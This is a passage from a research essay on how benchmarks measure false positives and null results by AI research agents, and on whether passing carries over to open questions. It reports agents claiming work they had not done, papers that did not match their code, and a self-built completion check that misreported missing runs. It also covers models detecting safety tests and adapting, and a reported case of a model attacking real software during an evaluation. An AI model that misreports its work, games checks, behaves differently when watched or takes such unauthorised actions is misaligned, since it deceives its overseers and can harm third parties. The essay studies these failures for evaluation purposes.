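The published percentages fit this explanation. On 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalyzed, most of them with original data, Opus agreed with the paper 95% of the time. Its overall agreement was 80%, so it must have agreed on only about two-thirds of the other 87, which relied more on replication data. Those studies may also have been harder for other reasons.

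The human analysts agreed with the paper on 83% of the 82 studies. This doesn't show that Opus was more accurate, because it had been told to test one specific claim, while the human analysts could follow their own approach. Opus's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Prompt wording made little difference here. Opus agreed with the paper on 82% of studies when told to expect the claim to hold up and on 77% when told to be sceptical.

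### New data

ReplicatorBench is the only one of these evaluations designed around both successful and failed replications. It is the first part of a larger project to test agents as researchers, described in the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026). For *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) started with published claims that human teams had retested on new data. They kept claims that a single numerical test could decide and for which the replication plan, data and code were available. Of the 39 remaining claims, 20 met the replicators' criterion and 19 did not. That criterion was usually a significant effect at the 5% level in the same direction as the original.

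The agent works through three stages:

1. **Extraction.** It reads the original paper and fills in 24 fields about the claim, data, method and results. For 19 studies whose new data are online, it also has to find them.
2. **Generation.** It writes a plan with 30 fields before running anything, then carries out the analysis and fixes errors as they come up. The grader checks ten points, such as whether the code ran.
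3. **Interpretation.** It compares its output with the plan and the original result, fills in 13 more fields, and concludes whether the claim met the criterion.

A language model grades the written fields on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–100. The final verdict can be scored without a model's judgement, by checking whether it matches the human replicators' verdict.

| Model | Extraction | Plan | Running the analysis | Interpretation | Correct verdicts |
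|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| o3 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 of 39 (49%) |

The written work scored much better than the verdicts. GPT-4o, as the grader, gave o3 95 out of 100 for interpretation, although a third of o3's verdicts were wrong. When GPT-5 was the grader, o3's interpretation score fell to 72 and GPT-4o's own fell from 82 to 53. GPT-5-mini's verdicts were no better than a coin toss. With only 39 claims, the 95% interval for GPT-5's verdict accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%.

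Agents were worst at finding new data. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of the 19 studies and every required source for only three, even though a link to the US Census Bureau's home page counted as finding a particular set of population tables. A failed search could not affect the verdict, because the benchmark supplied the right data for the later stages.

In the main comparison, the benchmark also supplied the replicators' code, which the agent translated into Python. Even with the correct data and a working analysis, GPT-5 got nearly a quarter of the verdicts wrong. In one case, the translated code loaded a file with almost the same name as the right one, so it ran without errors but gave the wrong conclusion. GPT-5's verdicts agreed with the replicators' less often when it had the data but not the code.

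### Separating the two kinds of error in ReplicatorBench

Nguyen and colleagues average their verdict scores over the two groups of claims, which hides the false positive rate. It is possible to work back from the averages, but only part of the way. GPT-5's average recall is 77.78%, where recall is the share of a group's claims that the agent classified correctly. With groups of 20 and 19, 30 correct verdicts cannot give an average above 77.5%. Groups of 21 and 18 fit exactly, with 14 and 16 correct:

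(14/21 + 16/18) / 2 = 77.78%

The same split reproduces GPT-5's published precision and all of GPT-4o's figures, so the answer key behind the scores probably differs by one or two claims from the one in the paper's description. The averages don't show which group has 21 claims, and the answer matters a great deal:

| If the group of 21 holds the claims that | Detection rate | False positive rate |
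|---|---|---|
| replicated | 14 of 21 (67%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| failed to replicate | 16 of 18 (89%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |

GPT-5 was either fairly cautious or wrong about a third of the failed replications. The researchers counted inconclusive answers as errors, so some of these false positives may be "cannot tell" answers. Publishing the full table of verdicts for each model would show how many answers were wrong and how many were inconclusive.

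The 19 failed replications would also have to pass an equivalence test before they could serve as negative controls. Even if all 19 passed and an agent reported no effects in them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%.

Unlike the other evaluations, ReplicatorBench's failed replications test whether an agent accepts that new data do not support an effect after reading a paper that argues for it. But the agent has little opportunity to search for a better result, because the replicators' criterion, data and usually code are fixed. ReplicatorBench therefore mainly tests whether an agent correctly reports an unwelcome result once it has one.

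None of the four models is newer than GPT-5. The Center for Open Science reports that ReplicatorBench is now part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs agents under standard conditions and controls for cost, so results for newer models should follow.

The same team is now building a robustness benchmark. It will test how agents handle data that can be analyzed in several equally justifiable ways, and whether their choices are consistent, justified and transparent. As of June 2026, the team had not released the protocols or any results. The benchmark will probably include claims on which competent analysts disagree, and such claims are poorly suited to testing agents on settled questions. It could still show whether an agent reports when the answer depends on the choice of analysis.

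### A question and little else

In FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues give the agent a research question but withhold the method and the conclusion. A language model first breaks each source paper into a tree, with the broad question at the top, narrower questions below it and individual experiments at the bottom. The researchers pick an experiment behind one of the main figures or tables, then give the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and the measure of success. In one task, the agent must determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. In the published answer, accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

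The core set has 30 such tasks about the behavior of language models. Scores are F₁ for matching the paper's claims:

| Agent | F₁ |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 46.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 37.9 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 31.9 |

OpenHands is an open-source agent system. The three agents tested averaged below 25 on ten further tasks about computer vision and neural networks. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are a baseline rather than a guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

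Results varied widely between runs. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, as two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Agents did best when the experiment was obvious from the question and worst when they had to design a control. In a task on racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers had removed every mention of race from patients' notes and then added back a single label, so that nothing else differed. The agents added the label to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two agents scored zero in every run, and none averaged above 34.

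FIRE-Bench doesn't count null findings separately. A null can appear only as one of several claims in the answer key. The breakdown of false claims also doesn't give a false positive rate. Between 42% and 71% of the false claims contradicted the paper, but this category includes both reporting an absent effect and denying a real one.

The check for contamination is also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the models' training cutoffs. On hard tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 22.6 on the older papers and 31.0 on the newer ones, but on medium tasks it scored 44.5 on the older papers and 23.1 on the newer ones. Each average covers five to seven tasks, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from memory.

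### Hypothesis tests with a reject-or-not key

P-Bench is the most promising source of further null results. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's 425 tasks from economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. The agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. Experts checked each answer against a logged run of the reference analysis.

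Some tasks contain traps that produce false positives, such as outliers or observations that are not independent. In one, the agent must determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its share of cancer cells. A few extreme values make an ordinary regression highly significant, but a rank-based test shows no association. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers, ran the regression anyway and reported an association. The answer key therefore includes null results, but it is unclear how many.

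P-Bench's answer key has no "cannot tell" option, so it accepts the same answer whether the effect is negligible or the data are too weak to tell. To use these tasks as negative controls, an evaluator would need to calculate confidence intervals and keep only the tasks with precise estimates.

The paper also introduces Fisher-R1, a small model trained on simulated hypothesis tests, which outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on P-Bench. Some of its training datasets were built with no effect, but the answer marked correct for each dataset is the result of the standard test. About one null dataset in 20 will be significant by chance, and for those the answer marked correct is to reject the null hypothesis. This is reasonable for teaching a model to run the test properly, but an evaluator who copied the design would measure only the false positives that an agent adds to those of the standard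 test.

### Results that are false on purpose

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether agents doubt false results. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into text simulations in which the agent picks a topic, proposes a study and reads the result. The simulation returns a plausible false result that contradicts the paper with a probability that Cui sets in steps of 10%. The agent can then repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. Cui counts a false result as caught if the agent repeats the study immediately.

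When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether they were valid, many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During the longer simulation, the share they caught could fall below half. Cui concludes that long tasks weaken critical judgement, but the two numbers are hard to compare because an agent that seldom repeats any study will catch few false results in the simulation, however good its judgement is. A fair measure would also count how often the agent repeats studies whose results are true.

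The false results differ from the true ones mainly because they contradict the paper, and the agent has no data to check. An agent that remembers the paper therefore has an advantage, and Cui found that performance dropped on papers published after the models' training cutoffs. The correct conclusions are always the paper's own, so InquiTree tests whether an agent can doubt individual results, not whether it can reach a null verdict.

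### Human teams with and without AI

Brodeur and colleagues (2025) report the main randomised comparison with people in *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results and looked for errors in the analyses. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some could give it only minimal guidance.

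Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often. Teams without AI did so 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. They also found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The AI was ChatGPT as of 2024, and the gap in reproduction has probably narrowed a great deal since then, because Claude Code now answers 93% of SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks without help. There is less reason to think the gap in finding errors has narrowed. A coding mistake can create an effect that reproduces perfectly, and an agent that only matches published numbers will confirm it. None of the eight evaluations scores agents on finding such mistakes in the original work.

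### Recovery and restraint

Recovery means finding a real effect, and restraint means not reporting an effect when there is none. The table shows that existing evaluations do little to test restraint.

| Evaluation | What the agent gets | Size | Null or failed replication as the right answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | Data and code | 221 tasks | Unclear, at most 29 yes-or-no tasks (10 others lack data) | 93% and 62% correct |
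| Kohler and colleagues | Data and a description of the methods | 48 papers | None, no verdict required | 75–91% of signs match |
| ReplicationBench | Masked paper and data | 111 tasks | None, all answers are quantities | Best score 22% |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Claim, paper and data | 180 claims | Apparently none | 80–83% same conclusion |
| ReplicatorBench | Claim, paper, new data and usually code | 39 claims | 19 (18 or 21 according to its scores) | 49–77% correct verdicts |
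| FIRE-Bench | Question and datasets | 30 core tasks, 10 others | Not counted separately | F₁ of 32–47 on the core tasks |
| P-Bench | Question and data | 425 tasks | Some, number unclear | Fisher-R1 beats GPT-5.4 |
| InquiTree | Topic and simulated results | 30 papers | None, but some results are false | At most 0.30 for conclusions |

Most of these tests favor positive findings, partly because they are built carefully. Builders want answers they can confirm, so they choose papers whose results reproduce, and most published results are positive. As a result, an agent can score high on most of these tests whatever its false positive rate.

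An evaluator could correct much of this with existing material. The reports from Holtdirk and colleagues' agents name the main predictor in each of the 180 studies. Shuffling that predictor's values, within groups where there is confounding to preserve, would give each claim a matching dataset with no effect. The agent would get the claim and the data but not the paper, and could answer "effect", "no effect" or "cannot tell". The researchers capped each run at $5, so one run on every shuffled dataset would cost at most $900. The 180 shuffled datasets would be about as many negative controls as an evaluator needs to rule out a false positive rate of 5% while allowing four errors.

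## Whether a pass carries over to open questions

A pass shows that an agent can answer settled questions. It matters to users only if the agent's error rates stay about the same on questions nobody has answered. For that to happen, open questions must resemble settled ones, the agent must work the same way when nobody is testing it, and its developer must not have trained it on the test. When drug-safety researchers calibrate an estimate, they also assume that new questions resemble old ones, and critics have attacked that assumption.

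### What a settled question leaves out

By the time a question is settled, researchers have already done much of the hard work. In the flag study from Many Labs, the agent gets a file recording who saw a flag and how conservative their answers were. Someone starting from "do national symbols change political opinions?" would have to choose the symbol, the measure of opinion and the number of participants, and could make a mistake in each choice.

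Settled questions are also a selected group, because a question gets settled when its effect is large enough to show clearly or when measurements are precise enough to rule the effect out. Questions with small effects, noisy measures or disputed definitions tend to stay open, so open questions are probably harder on average, even when the agent gets them in the same format.

### Agents on two unpublished papers

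*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a table-prediction model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments.

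The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They got human help only with a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. On the detection question, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

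This is the mistake of treating a weak null result as evidence of absence. A test on settled questions will miss it if the evaluator always supplies enough data, so the evaluator should include positive controls where the agent decides how much evidence to collect. Suppose a new training method adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With eight runs of each method, the effect is four times its standard error, but with two runs of each, a correct significance test will usually not detect it. An agent that stops there and answers "no effect" has made the same mistake as the agent looking for a detector.

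An evaluator who looked only for false positives would have found little wrong with these agents. The logs contained no sign that the agents misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion, and the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative ones. Seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to search for significance or pick favourable results.

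Two papers are too few to show how common these failures are. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agent also had to write a paper and could not abstain, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result. When the researchers repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared, but stronger models have come out since.

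### Grading without an answer key

Having the original authors review each paper takes days of expert time. *Into the Unknown* reduces that time by having scientists set the standard in advance. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. One follow-up, for example, is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agent sees all the conditions, and an AI judge checks the agent's paper, code and logs against them.

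Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The judge found integrity problems in 114 of them. In 90, the paper did not match its code, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The overall standard is strict, since one missing record fails a paper. GPT-6 Astra still met 84% of the individual conditions on content and deliverables.

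Good scores on settled questions don't guarantee sound work on open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly all of Zhang and Li's single-cell questions correctly, but in *Into the Unknown* they passed the integrity check on only four and six of 15 papers, respectively. The tasks and standards are very different, and memory helped with the single-cell questions, so these figures don't measure how much performance falls on open problems.

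Agents' checks on their own work were often too lenient. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check reported all 41 runs finished even though four planned runs were missing.

The benchmark's AI judge agreed with scientists on all 41 of their criticisms about whether papers had met their goals. On broader scientific quality, the conditions covered 75% of the criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. None of the papers met every condition, so these results show that the judge can find faults, but not that it would recognise a successful paper. The judge still has to be tested on positive controls of its own, meaning papers already known to meet every condition.

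*TruthInsightBench* gives agents data from 40 published studies and a neutral goal, but hides the original conclusions. It scores the evidence for whatever the agents claim, which avoids writing separate conditions for every problem. Four agent programs, all using the same mid-level model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 80% of the points for a traceable path from data to claim. But they rarely tried negative controls of their own, and earned only 11 to 16% of the points for control tests, which include running the analysis on data with no signal.

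The score is a weak measure of whether a claim is true. An agent loses points for a false claim only if its own results or a recalculation clearly contradict the claim's direction, and it can lose at most 10 points in total this way. The builders also required each dataset to reproduce at least two of the original study's main results, so every dataset contains something to find. A single language model did all the grading, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

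| Design | Standard for judging the work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the authors of an unpublished paper | Expert judgment | Large samples and blind grading |
| *Into the Unknown* | Conditions that a scientist set in advance | A check on whether the conclusion is true |
| *TruthInsightBench* | A general checklist for evidence | A check on whether the conclusion is true, and datasets with nothing to find |
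| Settled questions | An answer key | The agent's choice of question and, usually, of measure |

Of these designs, only testing on settled questions lets an evaluator measure a false positive rate. The others can show whether an agent chooses sensible experiments and reports them honestly, so an evaluator who has the resources should also run one of them.

### Agents that suspect a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models read 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model did best within each commercial family. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being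 asked.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes newer evidence from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 about how often such awareness influences a model. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour audits, measurements of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

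OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether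 newer models did better in a safety test because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Most of this research is about safety tests, which a model may be able to pass just by choosing to behave well. On a settled question, the agent also has to get the answer right. An agent that knows it is being tested can't infer from this whether a particular dataset contains an effect, if the test mixes effects and nulls and neither kind looks artificial.

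An agent that suspects it is being tested could still work more or less carefully than usual. If it expects a trap, it might look harder for confounders, try fewer specifications or answer "no effect" in doubtful cases, and its false positive rate would then be lower in the test than in ordinary use. The rate could also be higher in the test, if the agent takes less care because it believes that nothing depends on the answer.

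To check whether an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, an evaluator can ask each question twice, once openly as a test and once as an ordinary work request with the usual untidy files. The data, evidence threshold and possible verdicts should be the same in both. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% in the test version and 15% in the work version, with the agent reporting an effect only in the work version for 12% of the negative controls and only in the test version for 2%. About 110 negative controls would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If no difference appears, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, so the evaluator should ask it afterwards, in separate sessions, whether each version looked like a test.

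In the study of two unpublished papers, the researchers told the agents that they were being evaluated. They argued that hiding this from capable models is increasingly impractical, and that being open let them explain exactly what they wanted. Telling the agents is reasonable for measuring what they can do, but they may make more errors in everyday work than they did in the study.

### Training on the test

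*Into the Unknown* suggests using its questions to train better agents, and the scores in *TruthInsightBench* are designed as feedback for agents that improve themselves. Both uses could make agents better at research. But once a developer has trained an agent on a set of questions, the agent's score on that set is much weaker evidence of how well it would do on other questions.

One thing an agent can learn from settled questions is how often the answer is "no effect". Take the earlier strict agent, with a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 45%, and assume again that it reduces its evidence to a normally distributed score. Training changes only its cut-off, to whatever gives the most correct answers on the training set:

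| Share of effects that are real in training | False positive rate | Detection rate | False discovery rate if a tenth of effects are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 78% | 72% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 25% | 33% |

The agent is equally good at telling effects from noise in both rows. A developer could therefore cut the agent's false positive rate from 22% to 1.4% just by adding nulls to the training data. Comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate, as described earlier, would show that the agent had not become better at telling effects from noise.

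Keeping some questions hidden helps reveal whether an agent was trained on the public ones. If an agent has a false positive rate of 2% on public nulls and 20% on similar hidden ones, it has probably learned something specific to the public set. The evaluator should build some hidden nulls by a different method, because an agent can also learn to recognise the traces of a particular shuffle or simulation. Agents that run on a developer's servers send the hidden questions there, and developers who receive a score after every attempt can gradually tune their agents to the hidden set. *TruthInsightBench* describes a plan to keep replacing its hidden tasks for this reason.

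Changing the proportion of nulls can expose an agent that has learned to expect a fixed mix. Suppose an agent gets 20 questions in one session and always reports ten effects. If ten of the questions have real effects, it could get everything right. With four real effects and 16 nulls, at least six of its reports are false, which is a false positive rate of at least 37.5%. This check works only if the agent sees several questions together, because in separate sessions it cannot keep track of how many effects it has reported.

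Mixing controls into real work is the most realistic option. A laboratory that uses an agent every day could make one job in 20 a negative control by shuffling the main predictor in a file like those the agent normally gets. The agent would have no obvious reason to treat that job differently. At this rate, the 59 error-free controls needed to rule out a false positive rate of 5% would take 1,180 jobs. The laboratory would need to keep a list of the controls so that nobody mistakes their results for findings, and should not give the agent both the original and shuffled files.

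### What a failure shows

An agent may pass because it remembers the answers, was trained on the test, or takes extra care when observed. These factors mostly make a test easier, so they do little to excuse a failure. If an agent still reports effects in null data, its users have no good reason to believe the effects it reports on open questions of the same kind.

A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose half of all agents are reliable on open questions and 90% of those pass the test. Half of the unreliable ones also pass, because they remember answers or have trained on similar questions. A pass then raises the probability that an agent is reliable from 50% to 64%, while a failure lowers it to 17%. Better safeguards would make a pass stronger evidence. If they cut the pass rate of unreliable agents to 10%, a pass would raise the probability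 to 90%.

Failures can also have causes other than poor research by the agent. The answer key may be wrong, or the data may contain an accidental pattern, as some of Liu's simulated returns did. A failure applies only to the agent with its current instructions. In Liu's experiment, adding one sentence to the instructions removed most of Opus 5.5's false positives. An agent that finds false patterns in stock returns might still design a good laboratory experiment.

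An agent's belief that it was only being tested is a weaker excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Likewise, an agent that is careless because it thinks an analysis doesn't matter could make the same assumption about a real one.

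### A study of transfer

To measure whether a pass carries over, researchers could test agents on settled questions and on open ones, then wait for answers to the open ones:

1. Choose questions that large studies are likely to settle within two years, such as those in preregistered replications and clinical trials, and fix the smallest effect of interest for each.
2. Record each agent's model version, tools and instructions, and measure its error rates on settled questions.
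3. Give the same agents the data already available on the open questions, and store their verdicts with a date.
4. When the large studies report, decide which questions are now settled, using the same rules as for the original test and without looking at the agents' verdicts.
5. Compare each agent's error rates on the two sets.

The existing data must be precise enough to support a verdict, or "cannot tell" will often be the right answer. Researchers could instead give agents the large study's data before publication. That would solve this problem, but it would test only how agents analyze data that someone else planned and collected.

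Comparing agents would need a large sample. Suppose 12 agents have false positive rates averaging 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the study tests them on 200 settled nulls and 30 nulls settled later. Even if the agents' true rates on the two sets matched perfectly, sampling error would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.78. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.39, short of the 0.58 needed for significance with 12 agents. Newer models may also do better on both sets because they are more capable, so researchers should check whether the test predicts later errors better than a general benchmark does.

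Changing one agent and seeing whether the improvement carries over would be more informative. Researchers could run Opus 5.5 with and without Liu's sentence about significance. If the sentence had the same effect on 30 later null results as on Liu's simulated ones, false positives would fall from about ten to one, a drop very unlikely to occur by chance. The same method could show whether training on a public question set improves an agent's judgment on new questions.

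Researchers could get some evidence sooner by checking whether an agent's error rates on settled psychology questions predict its error rates on settled medical ones. If they don't, there is little reason to expect error rates to carry over to open questions. *TruthInsightBench* also describes planned two-stage tasks, in which the agent records a claim and how to test it before receiving new data. These tasks would test claims the agent chose itself, and nobody would need to know the answers beforehand.

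Even a successful transfer study would cover only questions that someone settled soon afterwards. Questions that stay open for decades may be harder in ways the study cannot measure.
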